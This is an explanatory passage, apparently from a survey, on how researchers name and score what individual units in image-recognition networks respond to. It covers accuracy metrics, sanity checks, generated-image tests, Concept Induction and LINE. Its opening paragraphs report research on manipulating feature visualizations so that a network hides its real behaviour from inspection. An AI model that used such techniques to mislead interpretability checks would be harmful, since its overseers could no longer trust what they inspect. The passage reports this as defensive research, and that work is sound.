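Some researchers use synthetic images instead of photographs. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. After the goldfish attack, these images looked much the same as before, so they could have exposed it. But they are open to attacks of their own. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to GoogLeNet with a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form, the altered unit's value is

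A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where F responds to feathers, D responds to donuts and k is a very large number. On a photograph, the first term is zero and the unit responds to feathers. On a synthetic image, the second term is zero, so the search for the strongest image produces a donut. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

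*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) points out that anyone who inspected the network's structure could find such a circuit. Its method therefore changes only the existing weights and is meant to leave the network's internal responses unchanged.

Synthetic images can mislead even without an attack. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks process synthetic images largely along different paths from those they use for photographs. When Gale and colleagues showed people synthetic images for the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, at least 80% of viewers saw a common object for only 4% of the units. For those units, the object matched the category of the unit's top photograph only about a third of the time.

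## Measuring how accurate a label is

The Monarch butterfly unit had a top-patch precision of 98%, but it missed 95% of the Monarchs at the same threshold. A fair score for a label therefore has to cover many images, including those that show the concept but leave the unit inactive. Researchers have used many such scores, and which label comes out best often depends on the score.

### Two lists of numbers

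In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published tests of labels have the same structure. Each test compares two lists with one entry per image:

- a, the unit's activation on the image
- c, whether the image shows the concept, written as 1 or 0 or as a probability

A score is a formula that compares the two lists. A researcher has to choose the formula, who or what supplies c, whether an entry stands for a whole image or a single pixel, and which images to use. *Network Dissection*, for example, uses IoU as the formula, takes c from human outlines, treats each pixel as an entry, and uses the Broden images. When people judge a unit's top images, as in the human check of *Network Dissection*, they supply c only where a is high.

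Many formulas first apply a threshold to decide on which images the unit fires. The invented beak unit fired on 200 of 1,000 photographs. Of the 500 photographs with a beak, it fired on 150. This gives

- share of firings that show a beak: 150/200 = 75%
- hit rate: 150/500 = 30%
- IoU: 150/(200 + 500 − 150) = 0.27
- F1, the harmonic mean of the first two: 2 · 0.75 · 0.30/(0.75 + 0.30) = 0.43

The first figure is one minus the false share. If the threshold is so high that only the top patches exceed it, this figure equals the top-patch precision.

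Oikarinen and colleagues call this first figure "recall" and the hit rate "precision", because they treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. The label "beak" predicts 150 of the 200 firings, so its recall is 75%. It predicts a firing on 500 photographs, and 150 of those predictions are correct, so its precision is 30%. These terms can confuse readers of other papers. Zhou and colleagues, for example, treated the concept as the truth, so they used "precision" for what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall.

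Correlation needs no threshold. For n images, it is

ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c),

where μ is the mean of a list and σ its standard deviation. It is 1 if the activations rise and fall exactly in line with the concept and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. For the beak unit, counting each firing as 1 and everything else as 0, it is 0.25.

### Pets, dogs and animals

In the six-image example, the choice of score determines which label ranks highest. The images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires only on the dogs and the cat.

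| Label | Share of firings that fit the label ("recall") | Hit rate ("precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit fires on every image of a pet and on no other images, the share of its firings that fit the label is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". The hit rate, which is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 only for "pet", because firings that the label doesn't cover and images that fit the label but don't activate the unit both lower it.

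The correlation for "animal" is undefined here because every image shows an animal, so σ_c is zero. If we add six landscapes on which the unit stays inactive, the correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.77 for "dog" and 0.58 for "animal".

### Deleting half the labels and doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks that work for any score. Both checks start with a label that describes a unit well.

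1. Missing labels: delete each 1 in the list c with a probability of one half. The label now behaves like one that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a pet unit.

2. Extra labels: change zeros to ones at random until c has about twice as many ones. The label now behaves like one that is too broad, such as "animal".

A sound score should fall in both cases. The researchers scaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often it fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both checks. This requirement applied to real units, from eight sets covering vision and language models, and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

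Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The last of these summarises how precision and recall change as the researcher moves the cut-off for counting an image as an example of the concept. Two scores gave unclear results, and 11 failed. The table shows results on real units for 12 of the scores. Its last column comes from a separate test on units with known meanings.

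| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when labels were doubled | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that fit ("recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Hit rate ("precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
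| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

The AUC in the table is the score that INVERT uses. Oikarinen and colleagues call it "inverse AUC", again because they treat the unit as the ground truth.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images show a concept and a unit fires on exactly those 100. If we delete half of the concept's labels, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. AUC only falls to 0.99975, because the 50 images that lost their labels are a tiny share of the 99,950 now counted as not showing the concept. Accuracy only falls to 0.9995, because the unit and the label still agree on nearly every image. More of the scores passed on the bird attributes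 of CUB, each present in at least 5% of the images.

The last row of the table is relevant to studies that save money on labelling by calculating the correlation from a mixture of top images and random ones, for example 25 of each. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, doubling the number of images given its label adds false labels to another 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the 25 random images has a false label is only about 2.5%, so the score usually stays the same.

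The researchers repeated the checks on a vision transformer using narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, because real categories are not random halves of one another. The same five scores passed. The researchers present the checks as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed them, but its result in the known-unit test fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of units with known concepts. The other scores were unaffected. The next layer can subtract such a constant, so adding it makes no difference to how a unit functions.

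### Units whose meaning is known

An output unit for "goldfish" has a known correct name, so researchers can use it to test whether a score ranks right names above wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every combination of unit and name, then measured how well the scores separated correct combinations from the others. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one. Averaged over ten sets of units, correlation had the highest area, 0.88, while the share of firings that fit the label reached only 0.67.

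Results from one network explain much of the gap. For a vision transformer with 1,000 categories, the share of firings that fit the label scored 0.999, about as good as correlation. When the researchers added units and names for about 400 broader categories, that score fell to 0.08, while correlation still scored 0.94. If "goldfish" and "fish" are both on the list, for example, both names fit every top image of a goldfish unit.

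Correlation probably does well because it uses the full range of activations, whereas a single threshold rarely suits every unit. The evidence is less direct for hidden units because the test requires units with known meanings, and most of these were output units.

### CoSy: testing a label with generated images

A score needs the list c, and no dataset has annotations for every phrase that a labelling method might produce. *CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, avoids the problem by making new images from the label:

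1. Give the label to an image generator, in a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of beak", and produce about 50 pictures.

2. Run them through the network, together with a control set of ordinary photographs, and average the unit's activation map for each picture.

3. Compare the two groups of values with AUC and with the mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / s,

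where s is the standard deviation on the control images. If a unit averages 3 on generated beaks and 1 on the control images, and s is 0.5, the MAD is 4.

The researchers first tested this on output units of four networks. With the correct names, the mean AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 and the mean MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1. With random names, AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49 and MAD was close to zero. Generated images activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same category, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The method can therefore separate correct names from random ones, which is much easier than separating names with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

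They then compared labelling methods on 50 units from a late layer in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect had a mean AUC between 0.78 and 0.95, and INVERT was in a similar range. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from guessing. INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC, had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect on four of the networks, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD on five.

The poor results for MILAN and FALCON should be interpreted cautiously. MILAN produced descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw, so a low score could be due to a bad picture or a bad label. FALCON scored about 0.5 in a separate comparison on ResNet-18. It normally names only units that meet its criteria, but fewer than 50 units did, so the researchers switched the criteria off to sample units at random. The result is therefore weak evidence about the labels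 FALCON would normally give.

The test pictures can come from image search instead of a generator. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels on pictures from Google Images and accepted a label if at least 80% of the pictures for it activated the unit. Half of the 64 units passed. One of them, named "snowy mountain", was activated by 95% of the pictures for its label, but also by 53% of other pictures. If 1% of all photographs showed snowy mountains, about 98% of the photographs that activated the unit would show something else. For 29 of the 32 accepted units, a statistical test confirmed that the response to the named concept was stronger, but a reliable difference can still be far too small to justify the name.

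### Why generated images favour narrow labels

AUC and MAD both failed the missing-labels check, and Oikarinen and colleagues argue that tests with generated images can hardly avoid using scores that fail it. These tests count every generated image as an example of the concept and every control image as a counterexample. But some of the control photographs also show the concept, so the list c has missing labels from the start, and a score that penalized missing labels would penalize correct names for them.

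Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. In ImageNet, 118 of the 1,000 categories are dogs, so about 12% of the control photographs activate the unit as strongly as the generated images do. If the label is "dog", the AUC is about 1 − 0.118/2 = 0.94. If the label is "dalmatian", the AUC is the same, because every generated image still shows a dog. The test therefore could not reject "dalmatian", and if the unit responded slightly more to spotted coats, "dalmatian" would score higher than "dog". The test would reject "animal", because many of the generated animals would not activate the unit.

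The same researchers suggest measuring the hit rate on generated images and having people or a model judge whether the label fits the real photographs on which the unit fires. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of those photographs that fit the label. In the example, "dog" and "dalmatian" both have a hit rate of 1. Every firing is on a dog, but only about one in 118 is on a dalmatian, so F1 is 1 for "dog" and less than 0.02 for "dalmatian".

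Zaigrajew and colleagues, whose method LINE uses an image generator to search for labels, accept the objection. They note that neither of CoSy's scores passes both checks and that the benchmark may favour specific concepts, so they added a correlation over real photographs. They used SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to supply c. LINE also ranked first or second on every network by this score, so the generated images alone don't explain its good results. But which method ranks first can depend on the score. On two networks trained on scenes, LINE had the highest AUC, while Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation. Describe-and-Dissect captions crops of a unit's top images and has a language model summarise the captions.

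They also found that CoSy's scores depend on the generator. LINE and CoSy normally use the same one. When they gave LINE a different one, its CoSy scores fell, but the correlation over real photographs stayed about the same. Some of LINE's advantage on CoSy therefore came from choosing labels that suited the generator they shared, although LINE still scored higher than the other methods after the change.

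### Deciding which images show the concept

Even a good formula gives a wrong score if the list c is wrong. The four main sources of c differ in cost and in the errors they introduce.

| Source of c | Cost of testing one label | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | About $600 for 50,000 images, or $0.72 for a well-chosen sample | Careless answers, and missing expert knowledge |
| Existing annotations | Almost nothing | Objects that nobody marked, and concepts that are not on the list |
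| Image-text model | Some computing time | The same mistake on every image of a concept that the model misunderstands |
| Generated images | Computing time for about 50 pictures | Pictures that miss the concept, and unmarked examples in the control set |

Human raters can judge nearly any everyday concept, but most concepts are rare. If one appears in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of containing it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling in their crowdsourcing study. They were more likely to show raters an image if both the unit's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept were far from average. An image 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counted 1/50 as much in the result. This correction, which a plain mixture of top and random images lacks, keeps the estimate fair. The method needed about a thirtieth as many images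 as random sampling for the same error.

With 90 images per label and two raters for each, the expected error in the measured correlation was about 16% of its true value, or 12% if SigLIP's estimates helped to interpret the ratings. That is accurate enough to compare methods over many units, but a small difference between two labels for one unit would mean little. The raters were also not experts, which would favour simple labels over correct technical ones.

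Existing annotations can be used without new raters, but their vocabulary limits which labels they can test. Using them can also cause a correct response to be counted as an error. For example, if an ImageNet photograph of a bus is labelled "traffic light", a bus unit's response to it is counted as wrong. Because of these problems, existing annotations are more useful for common objects and scenes than for unusual concepts.

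An image-text model can score any phrase on any number of photographs, and the known-unit test gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this loses. For the 1,000 ordinary categories of the vision transformer, replacing the true labels with SigLIP's lowered the figure for correlation only from nearly 1 to 0.97. With the broader categories added, the same replacement lowered it from 0.94 to 0.70. SigLIP seems fairly reliable on specific objects and much less reliable at separating broad categories from narrow ones.

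The quality of generated images depends on the prompt. *CoSy* compared generated pictures with real ones of the same category, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. For ImageNet's objects, a prompt for a realistic close-up scored highest, at 0.72, while a prompt for a painting scored 0.64. For scenes, a plain "photo of" worked better than a close-up. A close-up can't show a whole kitchen, so using one prompt for everything could give correct scene labels low scores.

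The crowdsourcing study tested five labelling methods on 100 units in each of two networks, and the rankings from people and models were broadly similar. In the human ratings, Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.19 and CLIP-Dissect had 0.16. INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA (a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit) each had about 0.12. With SigLIP's labels, Linear Explanations also ranked first on both networks and CLIP-Dissect second.

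The agreement is weaker evidence because SigLIP also helped to interpret some of the ratings behind these averages. Without SigLIP's help, Describe-and-Dissect moved from third place to second on the ResNet-50. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but by only slightly more than one standard error on each.

The correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rater errors lower the figure somewhat, but Linear Explanations averaged only 0.24 and 0.30 even with SigLIP's own labels. A single short label leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained, even when it comes from the best of these methods.

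### Testing on images that played no part in choosing the label

A labelling method picks the best of many candidates, and some candidates score well by chance. Suppose a unit's activations are pure noise and a researcher compares them with 1,000 unrelated labels on 100 images. A typical correlation would be about 0.1 in either direction, but the best of the 1,000 would reach about 0.32. On 100 new images, the winning label's expected correlation would be zero.

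This effect shrinks as the number of images grows. For n images, the best of 1,000 unrelated labels reaches roughly 3.2/√n, which is 0.03 for 10,000 images and 0.014 for 50,000. The risk is therefore greatest for methods that choose a name from a few top patches and then report how well it fits those same patches.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing labels on one set of images and testing them on another. Their crowdsourcing study did not fully do this, since it used the ImageNet validation photographs both to choose labels and to collect ratings, except where a method required its own dataset. This probably did not change the main result, because with 50,000 photographs luck alone can explain very little of a correlation of 0.19. Bouanani and colleagues measured their scores on separate test images.

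Even a test on new images can be misleading if the same model both chooses and judges the label. Linear Explanations can use SigLIP to choose its labels, so a test that relies on SigLIP's estimates may score wrong labels as accurate. If SigLIP confuses two kinds of bird, for example, it could choose the wrong name and then confirm it on any number of new photographs. The human ratings help catch such errors because people are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes.

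The new images also need to separate the named concept from its usual surroundings, since a carton unit can keep the wrong name "cat" on every new sample from the same collection. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to do this by having an image model remove only the named object from a photograph. When they removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the unit named after it fell almost to zero. Removing the cat should leave the carton unit's activation high, which would show that its name is wrong. The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or distorted the rest of the picture, so someone has to inspect the edited photographs before blaming the label for an unexpected result.

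## How much the vocabulary and the labels cover

A method may name ten units very accurately and find no good name for the other 500 in the layer. Two figures describe coverage. Unit coverage is the share of a layer's units that get a label that meets the method's standard. Vocabulary coverage is the share of words in the vocabulary that match at least one unit or set of units.

Either figure can be high while the other is low. Suppose a researcher uses a list of 20 bird parts to name the units in two layers of 100 units each.

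| | Units with an acceptable label | Unit coverage | Vocabulary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 90, all *beak* or *wing* | 90% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Second layer | 20, one for each part | 20% | 20/20 = 100% |

In the first layer, the researcher can say what nearly every unit responds to but can't find a unit for feet. In the second, the researcher can find a unit for every part, but 80 units have no name. AlexNet showed a milder version of the second pattern. It had detectors for 34 of 105 parts, but for any given kind of object, only about 7% of its units responded to one of that object's parts.

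Both figures depend on the word list. If the researcher adds 20 kinds of tree and no unit in the second layer matches them, vocabulary coverage drops from 100% to 50%, although the network hasn't changed. This makes vocabulary coverage hard to compare between different lists. Unit coverage usually stays the same or rises when the list grows, because each unit has more words to match.

### When the right word is missing

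Many methods return the best-scoring word even if nothing on the list fits. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit that *Network Dissection* labelled "bullring" because that was the closest match among the single concepts. The unit responds to many kinds of sports fields, including tennis courts and baseball fields, but not football fields.

With a "none" option or a minimum score, such a unit would get no label instead of a wrong one, but some correct labels would also be lost. Suppose a method names all 100 units in a layer and 60 of the names are correct. The researcher raises the minimum score until only 40 units keep their names, 36 of which are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but unit coverage falls from 100% to 40%, and 24 correct names are lost.

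A unit may also go unnamed because the list lacks a word for what it detects, or because it responds to a mixture that no word describes. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases, so someone has to look at the images.

Unit coverage can be low under a strict rule. In FALCON, Kalibhat and colleagues considered only units with more than ten strongly activating images, and roughly 20% of the units met this criterion. This percentage does not directly measure label accuracy, because the rule concerns only how strongly and how often a unit responds. Some units that met the criterion still had top images with no visible theme, such as one that responded to both mushrooms and water towers. In a ResNet-18, *CoSy* could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4.

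FALCON also needs a limit on how many words to accept for each unit. In a test with online workers, 94.6% of the top-ranked words were relevant to their unit's images, compared with 84.2% of the top six words. But accepting only the top-ranked word for each unit would keep just 18.7% of the relevant words among the top six.

To explain more of the network, Kalibhat and colleagues looked at images that strongly activate several units at once. One unit responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that activated both showed only morel-like textures. The images that activated the first unit and a third showed coral reefs. Groups like these can be easier to name than single units, but "morel" would be a poor name for either unit alone. Bouanani and colleagues also object that the search for groups depends heavily on thresholds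 that researchers have to adjust for each model and dataset.

### Combining words with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas extended a fixed vocabulary by joining its words into logical formulas. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts from Broden and the same threshold and IoU score as *Network Dissection*.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search:

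1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.

2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR or NOT.

3. Score the new formulas, keep the ten best and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

In their worked example, "water" has an IoU of 0.14 with one unit. "Water OR river" raises it to 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" raises it to 0.16. The gain is much larger for the "bullring" unit, where the IoU rises from 0.05 for the single word to 0.12 for a three-concept formula and 0.17 for a ten-concept formula. The ten-concept formula lists several kinds of sports field and excludes football fields and railings.

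Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one-concept formulas to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas added little. For the average unit, even the best formula overlaps poorly with the unit's region, which leaves much of the unit's behaviour unexplained even at its highest activations.

A formula sometimes points to a concept that the word list lacks. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three things have vertical rails, which Broden does not label. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and found 28 like this, where the images had something in common but the words had no obvious connection. For another 50, both the images and the words were related, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". Ten units responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 40, or 31%, responded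 to at least some unrelated things, as in "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". A person still has to look at the images, because the formula for rails looks as arbitrary as the one for castles and bathrooms.

Longer formulas can also fit noise. Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the unit's region, and together they cover U pixels. Adding a concept with OR brings in *a* new pixels inside the region and *b* outside it, so the IoU becomes

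(I + a) / (U + b).

The IoU rises whenever a/b is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, this happens if more than about 6% of the new pixels lie inside the region. When the unit fires on only 0.5% of all pixels, a common concept is unlikely to overlap the region that much by accident, but a rare concept that appears in ten photographs could, if the unit happened to fire on something else in one of them. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to add each, the search tries roughly 300,000 formulas per unit by length ten, so there are many chances for such accidents.

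The best IoU also can't fall as the maximum length increases, since the search can always keep a shorter formula. Some of the 68% gain would therefore appear even if the extra words had no meaning. Measuring the IoU on new photographs would show how much.

Some evidence suggests that the extra words are not all noise. The network recognised scenes more accurately when units with a high IoU were active, with a correlation of 0.31 for formulas of up to ten concepts. This correlation increased with formula length, which would be surprising if the search had added only accidental matches. The correlation does not show which words in a particular formula are justified.

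Beam search can also miss the best formula, because the best combination may start from a concept that was not among the top ten. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, within the usual limits on how formulas are built. It saves time by calculating the highest IoU a formula could reach before comparing all its pixels. For example, if two concepts cover 30 and 20 of a unit's active pixels, joining them with OR covers at least 30 and at most 50. If the highest possible IoU is lower than that of a formula already found, the search can skip the combination.

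When concepts overlapped, as "cat" and "leg" do, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. The better-scoring formulas are not necessarily more accurate, because a search for the highest IoU on one set of images will also find any accidental match that raises it.

### Concept Induction

Another way to extend a vocabulary is to connect it to a much larger one. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. In such a hierarchy, photographs labelled "stool" and "armchair" can share a broader class such as "seat", even if nobody labelled either of them "seat".

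They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets, and named the 64 units in a late layer:

1. Run 1,370 photographs with object labels through the network and record each unit's highest activation.

2. Sort the photographs. Those that reach at least 80% of a unit's highest activation are its positive examples, and those at or below 20% are its negative examples.

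3. Search the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones.

4. Search Google Images for the label, collect up to 200 pictures and run 80% of them through the network. The researchers confirm the label if at least 80% of these pictures activate the unit.

5. Use the remaining pictures for a statistical test of whether the unit responds more strongly to them than to pictures for other labels.

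The search in step 3 scores a label by the share of photographs it sorts correctly, which the paper calls "coverage". This is a different measure from unit coverage. It is a weak guide to a label's quality, because if a unit had 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a label that fitted no photographs would score 0.99. All the labels scored above 0.96. The label "paper towels, jar" scored 0.999, but none of the 87 pictures found with those words activated its unit.

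Fourteen of the 64 units never responded to any image. Twenty of the other 50 had their labels confirmed, and 19 of those labels passed the statistical test at the 5% level. Unit coverage is therefore 30% (19 of the 64 units). The label that failed was "building". In the final test, its unit was active on 81% of the pictures for that label and on 73% of the other pictures.

One of the confirmed labels is "cross walk". Its unit was active on 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89%), compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels. Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate the unit were computer-generated. Some of the pictures for other labels that did activate it showed roads, so a label such as "road markings" might fit the unit as well.

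The paper defines "active" as reaching 80% of the unit's highest activation, but its figures don't fit this definition. For the crosswalk unit, the threshold would be 8.72. In the final test, 43 of 47 pictures supposedly reached it, so the mean activation across all 47 should have been at least 8.0, but the reported mean is 4.17. The percentages probably count any activation above zero, which is a much lower threshold.

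Because Dalal and colleagues list the results for every label, we can see what would happen with a different cut-off in step 4.

| Share of its own pictures that must activate the unit | Units accepted | Average for their own pictures | Average for other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27 | 87% | 54% |
| 80% | 20 | 93% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 96% | 61% |

A stricter cut-off lowers unit coverage and raises the hit rate. But the accepted units also respond more often to other pictures, because a unit that is active on nearly every picture easily passes a test of its hit rate. If the researchers had also required units to be active on fewer than 30% of other pictures, only three of the 20 would have remained: "cross walk", "mountain, bushes" and "open fireplace, coffee table".

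The statistical test does not solve this problem. The unit for "slope" passed with a p-value of 0.02, but its result corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.60, not far above guessing.

The researchers also repeated the test with the second-best label for each unit. Fourteen of these labels were confirmed, and all 14 passed the statistical test. For two units, the second label succeeded after the first had failed. One of these units was active on 66% of the pictures for "night table" but on 99% of those for "pillow". Some units therefore went unnamed because the search ranked the wrong word first, even though the vocabulary contained a better one.

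### Comparing Concept Induction with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied three naming methods to the same 64 units. CLIP-Dissect chose names from 20,000 common English words. They gave GPT-4, a language model, the object labels of a unit's positive examples and of a few negative ones, and asked it what set the positive examples apart. They then tested all the labels in the same way on pictures from Google Images.

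| Method | Confirmed units | Units that also passed the test | Unit coverage | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 30% | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 13% | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 39% | 14 |

The last column counts the labels in the paper's detailed results, while its text gives 19, 5 and 12. By either count, GPT-4 named the most units and Concept Induction produced the largest number of different labels. Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction performed best, but that conclusion depends on valuing the variety of labels over the number of units named.

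The labels vary partly in how specific they are. Five of the 18 labels from Concept Induction describe bathroom fixtures, such as "shower stall, cistern" and "flusher, soap dish". GPT-4 named four of these five units "bathroom" or "bathroom interior", and those labels passed too. The first of these units was active on 100% of the pictures for "shower stall, cistern" and 99% of those for "bathroom". We cannot tell from such close results whether the unit responds to the fixtures or to the whole room. The network had learned to recognise bathrooms as one of its ten scenes, so the broader name is at least plausible.

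CLIP-Dissect did badly here partly because it always returns a word. It named one unit "mississauga", a Canadian city, but only 30% of the pictures for that label activated the unit, compared with 57% of other pictures. It also named several units "restaurants", and the label failed the test for all of them. The comparison covers one layer of one small network, and only the other two methods had access to the photographs' object labels.

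The researchers also tested whether the whole layer contains information about each concept. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of all 64 units and tested it on new pictures. It recognised jars with 97% accuracy, although the only unit with "jar" in its name responded to none of the pictures found with its label. A vocabulary can therefore have much better coverage if a group of units counts as a match. Average accuracy was about 92% for the concepts from Concept Induction and for those from CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for those from GPT-4. Concept Induction supplied 69 concepts, about three times as many as either of the others.

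### LINE: adding words during the search

Even two million classes can lack the right word, and connecting them to photographs still requires object labels. LINE starts from a fixed list but lets a language model add to it. Zaigrajew and colleagues begin with the 1,000 category names of ImageNet and measure how strongly each category's photographs activate the unit. They then put the five best names and five random ones on a scoreboard and repeat these steps ten times:

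1. The language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new name.

2. An image generator makes five pictures of it.

3. The network processes the pictures, and the unit's average activation becomes the name's score.

Finally, the model generates one broader name based on the top three. The starting names are also scored on generated pictures, and the unit gets the name with the highest score.

For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then suggested names related to exercise, including "weightlifting", which scored higher. Its final suggestion, the broader "table-based exercise", scored lower, so "weightlifting" became the unit's name.

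On average, 25% of the winning names were missing from the starting list, and the highest share was 44%. The list had only 1,000 names, mostly objects and animals, so a longer one would probably have missed fewer. A new name counted as better if it produced a higher average activation on five generated pictures. It could win because of a lucky set of pictures, or because it was a slightly more effective prompt for something already on the list, so the 25% is not the share of units whose original names were wrong.

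The researchers compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 100 units in each of six networks. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on generated pictures | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Mean activation difference on generated pictures | 3.71 | 2.74 | 1.81 |
| Correlation on real photographs | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The first two scores come from *CoSy*, which rewards a strong response to generated pictures, as LINE's search does. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose names without generating pictures, so the benchmark favours LINE.

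The correlation on real photographs avoids this overlap, and LINE still scores highest, with an average about twice that of the other two methods. However, the correlations are all small. The paper prints them multiplied by ten, so the highest average for any method on any network, printed as 0.81, is actually 0.081. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a unit's activation on real photographs, at least when an image-text model judges the labels.

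The starting list still affects which names LINE finds. In a separate experiment, LINE failed to find "graduation attire" for a unit, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting names that had nothing to do with it. A name can also score poorly because the generator cannot draw it, as with the abstract phrase "weighted axis". For units that respond to several unrelated things, the search may follow only one of them. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds to 20, LINE kept finding better names until about the fifteenth. But generating the pictures already takes 88% of the computing time, so long searches require a lot of computation for a layer with thousands of units.
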